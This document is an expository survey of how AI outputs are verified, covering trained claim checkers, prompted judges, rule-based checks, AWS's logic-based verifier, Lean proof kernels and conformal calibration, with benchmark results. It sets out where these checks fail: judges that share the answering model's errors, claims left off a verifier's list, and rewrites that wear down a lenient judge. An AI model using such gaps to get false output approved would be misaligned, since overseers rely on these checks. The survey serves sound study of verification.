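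A small model trained to check claims against source texts can be almost as accurate as a large model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared verifiers on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims, judged 83.1% of them correctly, and GPT-4o judged 84.3% correctly. Labelling every claim true would have been correct 57.4% of the time.

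A prompted judge is a general language model with written instructions. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives an example prompt that tells the model to use only the facts in the document, reason briefly and finish with "YES" or "NO". The prompt also describes the model as having "access to a wealth of information", which it must ignore. If the model relies on its memory, it will accept true claims that the document doesn't support.

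The main public comparison is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 human-labelled test claims from eleven datasets. It scores judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a judge keeps and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Random guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, the best published single model scored 79.45% and Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 79.51%, a difference within the margin of error. *HalluGuard* (2025) had already reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model.

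The leading models are "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's system uses two of them and adds a general-purpose frontier model unless both confidently find the claim supported. Hobbs and Hinson compared the combination with each component on about 3,000 claims. The table converts their figures into error rates.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
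|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three combined | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

The balanced accuracies are close, but the errors differ a lot. If 10% of claims were unsupported, the combined system would release about 77% of all claims, 2.9% of them unsupported. Decision model A would release 84%, 3.8% of them unsupported. Every judge in the table accepts at least a fifth of unsupported claims. Part of the shortfall may come from the benchmark, since the leading systems all score only about 60% on ExpertQA, one of its datasets.

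Verifiers score much higher on claims that are easy to look up. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested an agent built on GPT-5.4 that could search the web and reply "uncertain". The agent withheld a verdict on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. The same model with plain web search answered all 95 and was right on 97.9%. Both made two errors, so withholding verdicts did not reduce errors in this small test.

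### Combining the verdicts

Errors on single claims add up in longer answers. If the combined system's errors on different claims are independent, its false rejection rate of 17.5% gives a fully supported answer with three claims a 56% chance (0.825³) of passing whole. With ten claims, the chance falls to 15%. Requiring every claim to pass also helps block bad answers, because an answer with one unsupported claim and two supported ones gets through only 15% of the time.

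Releasing claims one by one avoids most of this loss, but wrongly withholding one can make the rest misleading. If the claims are that leave lasts 16 weeks and that only full-time staff qualify, withholding the second would mislead a part-time employee.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) sets out explicit rules for combining verdicts. A language model splits the input into conditions and marks some as critical. A DeBERTa entailment model compares each condition with every evidence sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability. If the contradiction probability reaches its threshold, the condition counts as contradicted, even if another sentence supports it. Otherwise, the condition counts as supported if the entailment probability reaches its own threshold, and as missing if it doesn't.

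For the scientific claims in SciFact, the verifier marks a claim as refuted if any critical condition is contradicted, and as supported only if every critical condition is supported. Otherwise, it marks the claim as "not enough information". The rule is looser for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. A "yes" needs only one supported critical condition, provided that none is contradicted. The other critical conditions may have no evidence, which makes false acceptance more likely.

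The system then decides whether to withhold the result. For each critical condition, it subtracts the contradiction score from the entailment score. It uses the largest absolute difference as its confidence, so one clear condition can make the whole answer look certain.

On PubMedQA, accuracy ranged from 35% when GPT-5.2 wrote the conditions to 56% when Flan-T5, a much smaller and older model, wrote them. Withholding the least confident 20% of answers on this dataset raised the error rate among the rest for all six models, for example from 44% to 46% with Flan-T5. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that withholding low-confidence answers greatly reduces error, but the gains they report come from withholding a much larger share.

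Splitting each question into separate conditions also lowered accuracy here. When the researchers treated each question as a single condition, accuracy rose from 35% to 55% with GPT-5.2 and from 37.5% to 55% with Mistral Large. The judge, a DeBERTa model with no medical training, may have contributed to the low accuracy.

The SciFact results can't show whether the system separates supported claims from refuted ones. Accuracy was about 40% for every model. When the researchers switched off the entailment check, the system returned "not enough information" for every claim and scored 100%, which is possible only if every claim in the scored set carried that label. The 40% is therefore the share of claims on which the full system gave that verdict. Missing labels are one possible cause, since González and colleagues note that SciFact's test labels are no longer available.

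### Fixed rules

A program can check without judgement whether a quotation occurs in the source, whether a number matches, or whether a cited record is of the right type. Such rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they examine only the form of a claim. In the parental leave example, a number check would pass the faulty claim about pay because "80%" is on the page. It might also reject the correct claim about length because the page has "sixteen" and the draft has "16". Similarly, a quotation check can pass a sentence taken out of context and reject an accurate one over a changed apostrophe.

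*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a verifier built entirely from fixed rules. In the test, a conventional program worked out the best combination of credit cards for a customer, and a language model explained the choice. The model also had to list each claim's type and the records, names and numbers the claim relied on. The verifier checked those lists against the program's output and sent failed claims back for one repair. The counts below show how many claims still failed each check across 150 explanations per model. A claim can fail more than one check.

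| Check | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cited record exists | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Names are on the allowed list | 43 | 3 | 0 |
| Numbers match exactly | 97 | 84 | 1 |
| Record is of the required type | 652 | 753 | 841 |
| Claims passing all four checks | 28.0% | 41.3% | 54.3% |

Nearly all the remaining failures are claims that don't cite the required type of record. For instance, a claim that one card beats another must cite the record that names the winner in that spending category. A true claim can still break this rule. Sonnet has the most failures of this kind partly because it wrote about twice as many claims as GPT-4o mini. Before the repair, the verifier rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's. Gupta warns against reading these figures as rates of false statements.

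Three people also checked 25 claims against the same names and numbers. Their majority verdict matched the verifier's on only half of the claims that could be compared. The verifier rejected four claims that all three people accepted, mostly because it treated "2400.0" and "2400.00" as different numbers. Converting numbers to a standard form before comparing them would prevent this error.

False acceptance is harder to fix. The verifier checks only what the model lists, so a false figure that appears in the model's text but not on the list can pass. In one such case, the verifier had nothing to check and approved a claim that all three raters rejected.

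Hobbs and Hinson also included a rule that compares numbers. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, about 0.5% of each group. Because the test contained far more supported claims, about four in five of the rejections were wrong.

### Traceable claims can be false

*CANONIC* (Hadley, 2026) uses fixed rules to decide whether a text may enter a shared collection. Every term needs a definition, every claim must cite an entry in a permanent record, and the entry must fall within a stated period. Hadley acknowledges that this check "bounds what can be unaccountable, not what can be wrong". Anyone can look up the entry that an approved claim cites, but the entry itself may be false. An author can also satisfy the rules with circular definitions, an invented finding entered in the record, or a conveniently chosen period.

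In a test on 480 synthetic texts, there was almost no correlation (−0.01) between passing the rules and being sound. This result was close to inevitable because the test set was balanced between the two properties. The test confirms what the rules measure, but it can't show how often properly cited texts are wrong in practice.

The same rule is more reliable when whoever makes a claim can't write the records used to check it. Gupta's verifier compares numbers with the output of a separate program, so a number that matches at least comes from a real calculation. In Hadley's system, the person who makes a claim may also have written the entry it cites.

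Hadley also tested checks on meaning. A prompted language model separated sound from unsound general texts well, with a correlation of 0.87 between its ratings and the labels. However, three other language models had generated those labels from the same prose, so some of the correlation may reflect agreement between similar models. The correlation fell to 0.02 in an unfamiliar specialist subject. The model flagged only 17% of scientific abstracts retracted for fraud, because the fault lay in the data and the writing looked normal.

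Searching for evidence and testing whether it entailed the claim did better in the specialist subject, with a correlation of 0.41, but this method rejected 72% of true claims. Hadley had removed each test claim from the document collection before checking it, and often nothing left in the collection supported it. When the claims stayed in, the correlation was 1.0 because each claim could serve as its own evidence. The same flaw could affect any verifier whose document collection includes the model's earlier answers.

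### Errors that the model and the judge share

A judge's benchmark score can overstate how well it will catch a particular model's errors. Suppose a judge normally accepts 20% of false claims, but accepts 60% of those that rest on a mistake it would make itself. If a third of the answering model's errors rest on such mistakes, the judge will accept about 33% of that model's false claims. The two models may share mistakes because they learned from similar text, and may share more if one was derived from the other or both belong to the same family. *Pramana* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured answers from models of the same lineage.

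In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how often three small models from different companies, acting as judges, accept the same false claims. They made the claims by changing a number or a name in true statements from Wikipedia. When the judges had no source to consult, their misses had an average correlation of 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. To exclude the hardest cases, the researchers then looked at only the 214 false numbers that GPT-4o could detect. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of these, about three times as many as if their errors were independent. A system that asks for a second opinion only when its judges disagree can't catch such cases.

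Adding judges helps less than it seems. *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli that nine judges carry about as much independent information as two. Correlation between the judges' votes can explain this. Under a standard formula, *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two.

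Using a different kind of model as the verifier may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models with ordinary language models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of this overlap may come from disputed human labels, unstated conventions or every judge reading too literally, and the data weren't enough to separate these causes from shared training.

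These studies compare judges with each other, so they give only indirect evidence about a judge and the model it checks. Zhou and Lin's results suggest that giving judges a trusted source can reduce the errors they share. With a source, no detectable false number or name was still accepted by all three judges. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number accepted unanimously fell from ten to none, although the judges' misses still had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.25.

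The source has to contain the relevant evidence. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted sources for the scientific claims with the results of a simple keyword search, the judges still accepted only about 2% of false claims, compared with 21% without any source. But the share of true claims they accepted fell from 60% to about 30%.

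## What does a verifier based on formal logic guarantee?

A verifier based on formal logic guarantees that an approved claim follows from its rules, provided that the rules and the translation of the claim are correct. It checks the claim with a solver, a program that works out what follows from the rules, rather than relying on a language model to judge whether a text supports the claim. A solver without bugs makes no errors of logic, however intricate the rules are. The remaining errors come from translating ordinary language into logic, which language models usually do.

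The AWS verifier from the parental leave example, called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), works this way. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how ARc works and measure how often it is wrong. Nearly all of them work for AWS.

### From a written policy to rules

ARc splits the policy document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules. For the parental leave policy, the variables record whether an employee works full-time, how many months she has served and whether she is eligible. The rule looks like this:

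`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow means "if ... then", and each operator comes before the things it applies to. If the model writes a malformed rule, ARc sends it back with the error message for repair. ARc then combines the passages into one set of rules. Because two passages may use different names for the same thing, such as "tenureMonths" and "monthsOfService", ARc looks for variables with similar descriptions and merges them. One 274-page document became 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables.

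All this happens before any user asks a question, so people have time to check the rules. ARc flags rules that contradict each other and variables that no rule uses. Experts can read the rules in simplified English, or test them with questions whose answers they already know.

### Translating the answer

When a chatbot drafts an answer, three language models separately translate the user's statements into premises and the draft's claims into conclusions.

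ARc again uses the solver to compare the translations by meaning, so "more than 12 months" and "not 12 months or less" count as the same. The confidence in a pair of premises *P* and conclusion *C* is the share of translations from which "if *P*, then *C*" follows. ARc leaves out any translation that rules out *P*, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so "if *P*, then *C*" would follow from such a translation whatever *C* was.

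Suppose two of the three models translate the draft as "eligible" and the third as "not eligible". ARc has two competing pairs, with confidence 2/3 and 1/3. It requires 3/3 by default, so it reports that the translation is ambiguous and gives the operator an example where the two versions differ.

### The four verdicts

Once the translations agree, the solver searches for a counterexample, a set of values for all the variables that satisfies the rules and the premises but makes the conclusion false. If it proves that no counterexample exists, the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

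In the table, *M* stands for the rules and "⊨" means "entails".

| Verdict | Formal condition | Parental leave example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | She says she is both full-time and part-time |
| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | Full-time, 18 months, draft says "not eligible" |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | Full-time, 18 months, draft says "eligible" |
| Satisfiable | *M* ∧ *P* entails neither *C* nor ¬*C* | 18 months, hours unknown |

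A verdict of "satisfiable" means that the premises are insufficient, since the conclusion could be true or false without breaking any rule. "Impossible" means that the premises contradict themselves or the rules. No situation then satisfies both the rules *M* and the premises *P*, so no conclusion has a counterexample, and *M* ∧ *P* entails both *C* and ¬*C*. "Satisfiable" and "impossible" therefore match Belnap's "neither" and "both", respectively.

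This is also why ARc tests for Impossible first. If it tested for Valid first, it would approve any answer given to an employee who had contradicted herself.

An Impossible verdict can also come from a fault in the rules. An and colleagues used a language model to translate an airline's refund policy into rules. The policy gives no refund to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, but elsewhere it grants one to passengers who were denied boarding. The model turned these into two separate rules without making the second an exception to the first. When a passenger who had been denied boarding asked about a refund, both rules applied, and ARc returned Impossible along with the two rules. An and colleagues repeatedly found exceptions lost in this way.

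A result of "satisfiable" likewise has two possible causes. The user may have left out a fact, as in the table, or the policy may have no rule for her case, as with the handbook that doesn't mention employees with 12 months of service or less. Asking the user helps only if a fact is missing.

### A worked example

An and colleagues illustrate the system with a park's admission fees:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
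- Seniors get 40% off, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits worth $1 each. Credits cost $0.60 and come in batches of five. Anyone who uses them gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor finally spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers "No, $35.40 is not enough."

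Without credits, the answer looks right. The low-season fee is $37.50, the discount reduces it to $22.50, and the processing fee raises it to $32.50. With tax she would pay $35.75, which is 35 cents too much.

With credits, her discount falls to 25%, so the fee is $28.125 plus $10, or $38.125. She buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash, for a total of $32.125, or $35.3375 with tax. She gets in with six cents left. Only 15 credits works, because buying 10 would bring her bill to about $37.54, and 20 would cover more than half of the fee.

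ARc returned Satisfiable, with one case in which she buys credits and gets in and another in which she doesn't buy credits and can't get in. The researchers gave the same policy and answer to two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both approved the "No". Each ruled out credits because they reduce the discount.

Most people would call the chatbot's answer wrong, since the visitor can get in if she pays the right way. But ARc's rules describe one particular purchase, and the question doesn't specify whether that purchase includes credits, so ARc didn't return Invalid. Its logic can't express "there is some way to pay". A strict verifier withholds the answer under either verdict.

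### How often ARc is wrong

An and colleagues tested ARc on a modified version of ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, with answers that depend on conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 bad ones, mostly by removing a condition from a correct answer or reversing its conclusion. ARc generated the rules without human correction. It checked each of the 563 answers three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

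| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Withheld | 962 | 548 | 1,510 |
| Total | 1,131 | 558 | 1,689 |

An and colleagues report three main figures:

- soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%
- precision = 169/179 = 94.4%
- recall = 169/1,131 = 14.9%

An and colleagues use "soundness" to mean the share of all decisions that aren't wrong approvals, whereas in logic a sound system never proves anything false. About one in 18 released answers was wrong, a risk of 5.6%. The false acceptance rate is 1.8% and the false rejection rate is 85.1%.

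A verifier that rejected everything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues chose soundness as their measure because AWS's customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. They acknowledge that a verifier can score higher by withholding more answers, and they also report recall.

The ten wrong approvals may involve as few as four different answers, because ARc judged each answer three times. The test also can't show how well ARc distinguishes missing information from contradictory information, because only four of the 563 answers belonged in the Impossible category and the scoring treated all verdicts other than Valid alike. An and colleagues add that answers altered by a fixed recipe may not resemble the mistakes that language models make.

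### Comparison with language-model judges

The same test included prompted judges and MiniCheck, the small trained judge from the previous section.

| Verifier | Released | Of these, wrong | Precision | Recall | Soundness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARc, three translations agree | 179 | 10 | 94.4% | 14.9% | 99.4% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 205 | 14 | 93.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| ARc, one translation | 344 | 27 | 92.2% | 28.0% | 98.4% |
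| Three judgements, all agreeing | 396 | 30 | 92.4% | 32.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 435 | 35 | 92.0% | 35.4% | 97.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 671 | 49 | 92.7% | 55.0% | 97.1% |
| MiniCheck | 1,149 | 195 | 83.0% | 84.4% | 88.5% |

Only ARc and LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, reached the researchers' target of 99% soundness. LINC released just 76 answers, one of them wrong, and failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with five for ARc.

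ARc's lead over the judges comes mostly from withholding more answers. One judge, Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, released 671 answers, while ARc released 179. If an operator had released a random 179 of the judge's answers, about 13 would have been wrong. The judge's soundness would then have been 99.2% and its recall 14.7%, almost the same as ARc's. ARc's precision was 94.4% and the judge's was 92.7%, a difference within the margin of error, so on this test an answer that ARc approved was not clearly more reliable than one that a good judge approved.

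Requiring three translations to agree has a similar effect. Compared with a single translation, it removed 17 wrong approvals but also 148 right ones, leaving ARc with 179 approvals, ten of them wrong. Randomly discarding approvals until 179 remained would have left about 14 wrong ones, so agreement between the models identifies bad answers slightly better than chance. It also requires three model calls, and a check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

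With each approval, ARc also provides the translation and the rules that support it, an advantage the table leaves out. If an approval is wrong, an auditor can find out whether the translation or a rule was at fault. A company can then correct a faulty rule once, and the correction applies every time the rule is used.

An and colleagues tested ARc on 62 answers about the airline's refund policy, before and after people spent several hours correcting the rules. ARc approved 11 of the 44 correct answers before the corrections and 20 after, while its approvals of the 18 wrong answers fell from two to none. That is a large gain, but the people making the corrections had access to about two-thirds of the test cases. A verifier with a false acceptance rate of 15% would also have about a 5% chance of approving none of 18 wrong answers.

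### Rewriting with feedback

A chatbot can use ARc's feedback to rewrite a withheld answer. In the park example, the feedback shows that the answer depends only on credits, so the model could write "Yes, if you buy 15 credits."

An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, after people had reviewed the rules. ARc approved 9% of the original answers and 46% after three rounds of rewriting. The chance of success depended on the first verdict. Within five rounds, ARc approved 83% of the answers it had first marked Invalid, 69% of those marked Satisfiable, 40% of those it couldn't translate and 25% of those with ambiguous translations. For the last two groups, changing the rules worked better, for instance by adding a missing variable. No answer marked Impossible passed, presumably because rewriting an answer doesn't remove a contradiction from the question or the rules.

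The rise to 46% is a rise in ARc's own approvals, and An and colleagues don't report how many of the rewritten answers were correct. Each new attempt is also another chance for a wrong answer to pass.

On the modified ConditionalQA, where nobody had reviewed the rules, approvals rose more slowly, from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten. That test included 14 questions that the documents don't answer, so approving any answer to them was a mistake. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, ARc had approved one of the 14. In the same process, a panel of language-model judges had approved nine, and three other judges had approved all 14. ARc's strictness matters more here than in the single-round comparison, because each rewrite gives a lenient judge another chance to approve an answer it should reject.

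### What exactly does the solver prove?

When ARc returns Valid, the solver has proved that the conclusion is true in every situation that satisfies the rules and the premises. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, contrast this kind of certificate with accuracy, which is an average over many outputs. Even 99.9% accuracy doesn't establish that a particular output is correct.

SATNet, a neural network that learned Sudoku from examples, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. NeurASP uses a neural network only to read the digits from an image and leaves the rest to a solver. Its grids always obey the rules of Sudoku, given the digits it has read. If the network misreads a 1 as a 7, however, the solver may produce a valid solution to a different puzzle from the one in the image.

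ARc can misread in the same way. Suppose an employee writes that she has worked full-time for 20 weeks, and all three language models enter 20 as the number of months. Because they agree, the confidence is 1.0. The solver then correctly proves that someone with 20 months of service is eligible, but this is the wrong answer for the employee. To prevent this, AWS advises companies to describe each variable in detail, including its unit and how to convert from other units.

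The proof also doesn't cover text that ARc couldn't translate, such as the fake doctor's note in the homework example. An operator can easily miss this because a draft with one proved claim and one untranslated claim could count as Valid overall. ARc checks each claim separately and takes the worst verdict as the overall result, but AWS's ranking of verdicts doesn't include the notice for untranslated text. A strict operator would withhold any draft with untranslated text, which would reduce coverage even further.

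A solver also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has written as a rule. In *Model-Driven Requirements Configuration with Three-Valued Uncertainty Scoring*, Ibrahim (2026) had a language model choose features for 37 software projects from a catalogue, while a program enforced rules such as "exactly one database". About a quarter of the model's decisions satisfied every rule but went beyond what the project description called for. The program had no rule for rejecting them, even if the client would have wanted something else.

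### Checking the translation itself

ARc compares language models with one another, so it can't detect a misreading that they all share. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) instead checks a language model's translation against an English grammar that linguists wrote by hand. A program uses the grammar to derive the possible readings of a sentence and converts each reading into logic. A solver then tests whether the model's translation is equivalent to any of them.

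"Every student read a book", for example, has two readings. The students may all have read the same book, or each may have read a different one. FOL-Proof accepts a translation that matches either reading.

FOL-Proof returns one of four verdicts. "Certified" means that the translation matches a reading of the sentence. "NotDerivable" means that FOL-Proof completed its search and the translation matches none of the readings it can handle. "InvalidCandidate" means that the formula is malformed. In all other cases, such as when the grammar can't parse the sentence or the solver runs out of time, FOL-Proof returns "Abstain" rather than treating the unfinished check as an error in the translation.

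Clark and Katz tested FOL-Proof on 2,000 translations of long sentences, half of which contained one deliberate error. It judged all of them correctly, while the best language-model judge, a small model, judged about 74.4% correctly. On 3,000 translations written by small language models, FOL-Proof matched the reference labels 99.7% of the time and wrongly accepted ten translations.

Five of those ten involve sentences like "Some employee does not qualify". FOL-Proof certified a translation meaning "no employee qualifies", because the grammar permits that reading, although speakers seldom intend it. The guarantee holds only if a person could reasonably mean every reading the grammar produces, which is not the case here. Clark and Katz regard the other five as true ambiguities that the reference labels did not reflect.

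They also passed reasoning problems to a program that draws the conclusions, only when FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. On three benchmarks, all the resulting answers were correct, but the system answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions, because one uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. When the system skipped certification and used the first translation that ran, 85% to 99% of its answers were correct.

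Staff handbooks would be harder, because Clark and Katz had to adapt the program to each benchmark's conventions, and it doesn't recognise synonyms in general. A translation that uses "worker" for a sentence about an "employee" might fail for that reason alone.

### Proofs in Lean

Mathematicians face the same translation problem when they use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checking program, the kernel, takes a proof that a person or an AI system has already written, whereas a solver searches for one. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended theorem.

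Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The faulty version omits "positive", and Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would discover this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the easier statement.

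Reading a formal statement can be a lot of work. One version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. A reader of the AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these carefully.

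Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind that website's claims. Six kernels accepted all the files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the text. A Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem still establishes the theorem, whatever argument it uses. But it doesn't show that the written argument is right, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse a step from that argument.

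The kernel itself can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, published in July 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check, and an older version of a separate kernel also accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving a report of the problem.

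Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that its method can't accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent. Bugs in the software that runs it could still cause errors. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used this kernel in November 2026 to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When several independent kernels accept a proof, a mistake is now more likely to be in the statement than in the checking.

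### OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

None of the three came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts did. By contrast, every argument in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, had a Lean proof.

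The three withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean kept such errors out of the other manuscripts, because a single error explains all three. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error occurring at random would more likely than not have been in one of them. Still, a complete Lean proof of the faulty argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

The manuscripts with Lean code also vary in how much the code covers. Of 290 theorems with such code, the Xena Project counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked the main result.

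## What can statistical calibration guarantee?

Statistical calibration uses labelled past answers to set the verifier's threshold. It can keep the share of answers that contain a false claim below a chosen limit, such as 10%, without anyone turning the handbook into rules. The limit holds on average for future answers, regardless of how the language model works or how good the verifier's scores are. However, a verifier with poor scores has to withhold more to stay within the limit.

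The proof does assume that past and future answers are exchangeable.

### Exchangeability

Answers are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order. If 19 labelled answers and one new answer are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from best to worst.

Answers to questions drawn independently from the same pool are exchangeable, but exchangeability doesn't require independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

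A staff chatbot can easily break the exchangeability condition. The company may switch to another language model, which makes different mistakes. It may change its leave policy after labelling the answers, or employees may start asking about a new pension scheme. Drafts that the model rewrites after a rejection aren't exchangeable with first drafts either. The company also can't calibrate on answers it used to design the score, because the score will probably work better on those than on new ones.

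### From 19 labelled answers to a threshold

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that compares a new case with labelled past cases to bound the chance of an error. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) apply it to the claims in a language model's answer and call the method conformal factuality. Each claim receives a score for how likely it is to be true. The verifier removes every claim that scores at or below a threshold, and a language model merges the remaining claims into a shorter answer.

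To set the threshold, the method first scores each calibration answer. This score is the lowest threshold that would remove all the answer's false claims, which equals the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Suppose the parental leave draft has claims about length, notice and pay that score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the labeller marks only the pay claim as false. The answer's score is then 0.60. An answer without false claims gets 0, which is below the score of any claim.

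Here are invented scores for 19 calibration answers, in ascending order:

0, 0, 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44, 0.49, 0.53, 0.58, 0.62, 0.67, 0.71, 0.78, **0.84**, 0.93

With *n* calibration answers and an error limit of *ε*, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For 19 answers and a 10% limit, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is 0.84. If a new draft has the same claim scores as the parental leave draft, the verifier keeps only the claim about length. It removes the false claim about pay, but also the correct one about notice.

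The proof is short. Add the new answer's score to the 19 old ones. Because the answers are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. If it is among the 18 lowest, it is no higher than 0.84, so the threshold removes every false claim in the new answer. The chance of this is 18/20, or 90%. In general,

P(no false claim remains) ≥ *k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *ε*

If no two answers have the same score, this probability is also at most 1 − *ε* + 1/(*n* + 1), so the threshold is hardly stricter than it needs to be for the scores it uses. With 19 answers, the strictest limit available is 5%, which puts the threshold at the highest score, 0.93.

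The proof holds for any source of claim scores, including an entailment model, a prompted judge or a random number generator. With random scores, the verifier would still satisfy the limit, but it would be as likely to remove true claims as false ones.

The model's answers can also meet the 10% limit without any filtering by the verifier. If only one of the 19 calibration answers had contained a false claim, the 18th smallest score would have been 0, and the verifier would release every claim.

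### What the 90% refers to

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 inputs from each of three datasets: requests for biographies, questions typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. To score a claim, they had GPT-4 answer the question five more times and counted how many of those answers contained the claim.

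At a 20% error limit, the share of biographies without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, but filtering removed about half of the claims. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed his date of birth and supposed award nominations but kept the claims about his career. In the other two datasets, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points, and filtering removed about a quarter of the claims for the Google questions and about a tenth for the mathematics problems.

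The 90% in the worked example is an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have collected. The company has only one, which may be unrepresentative. If the 19 answers are independent and no two scores are equal, there is a 42% chance that the threshold lets through more errors than the 10% limit, and an 8% chance that it lets through more than 20%. The standard deviation of the true error rate falls from about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration answers to about 0.9 with 999.

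Mohri and Hashimoto saw this variation in practice. They randomly split each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits, although some of this is because each test half held only 25 answers.

The guarantee also depends on the labels, because it limits only what they count as errors. If the labels record whether the handbook supports each claim, the guarantee limits unsupported claims rather than false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as correct, so their guarantee doesn't cover such statements.

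### Empty answers count as correct

When the verifier removes every claim, the empty answer that remains contains no false claims and so counts as correct. This can make the limit much weaker than it sounds. Suppose the verifier empties 600 out of 1,000 answers. A 10% limit still allows 100 answers with a false claim, and all of them must be among the 400 that users receive. The risk can therefore be as high as 25%. In general,

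risk ≤ *ε* / coverage

If the verifier left 90% of answers empty, every answer that reached a user could contain a false claim and the system would still be within its 10% limit.

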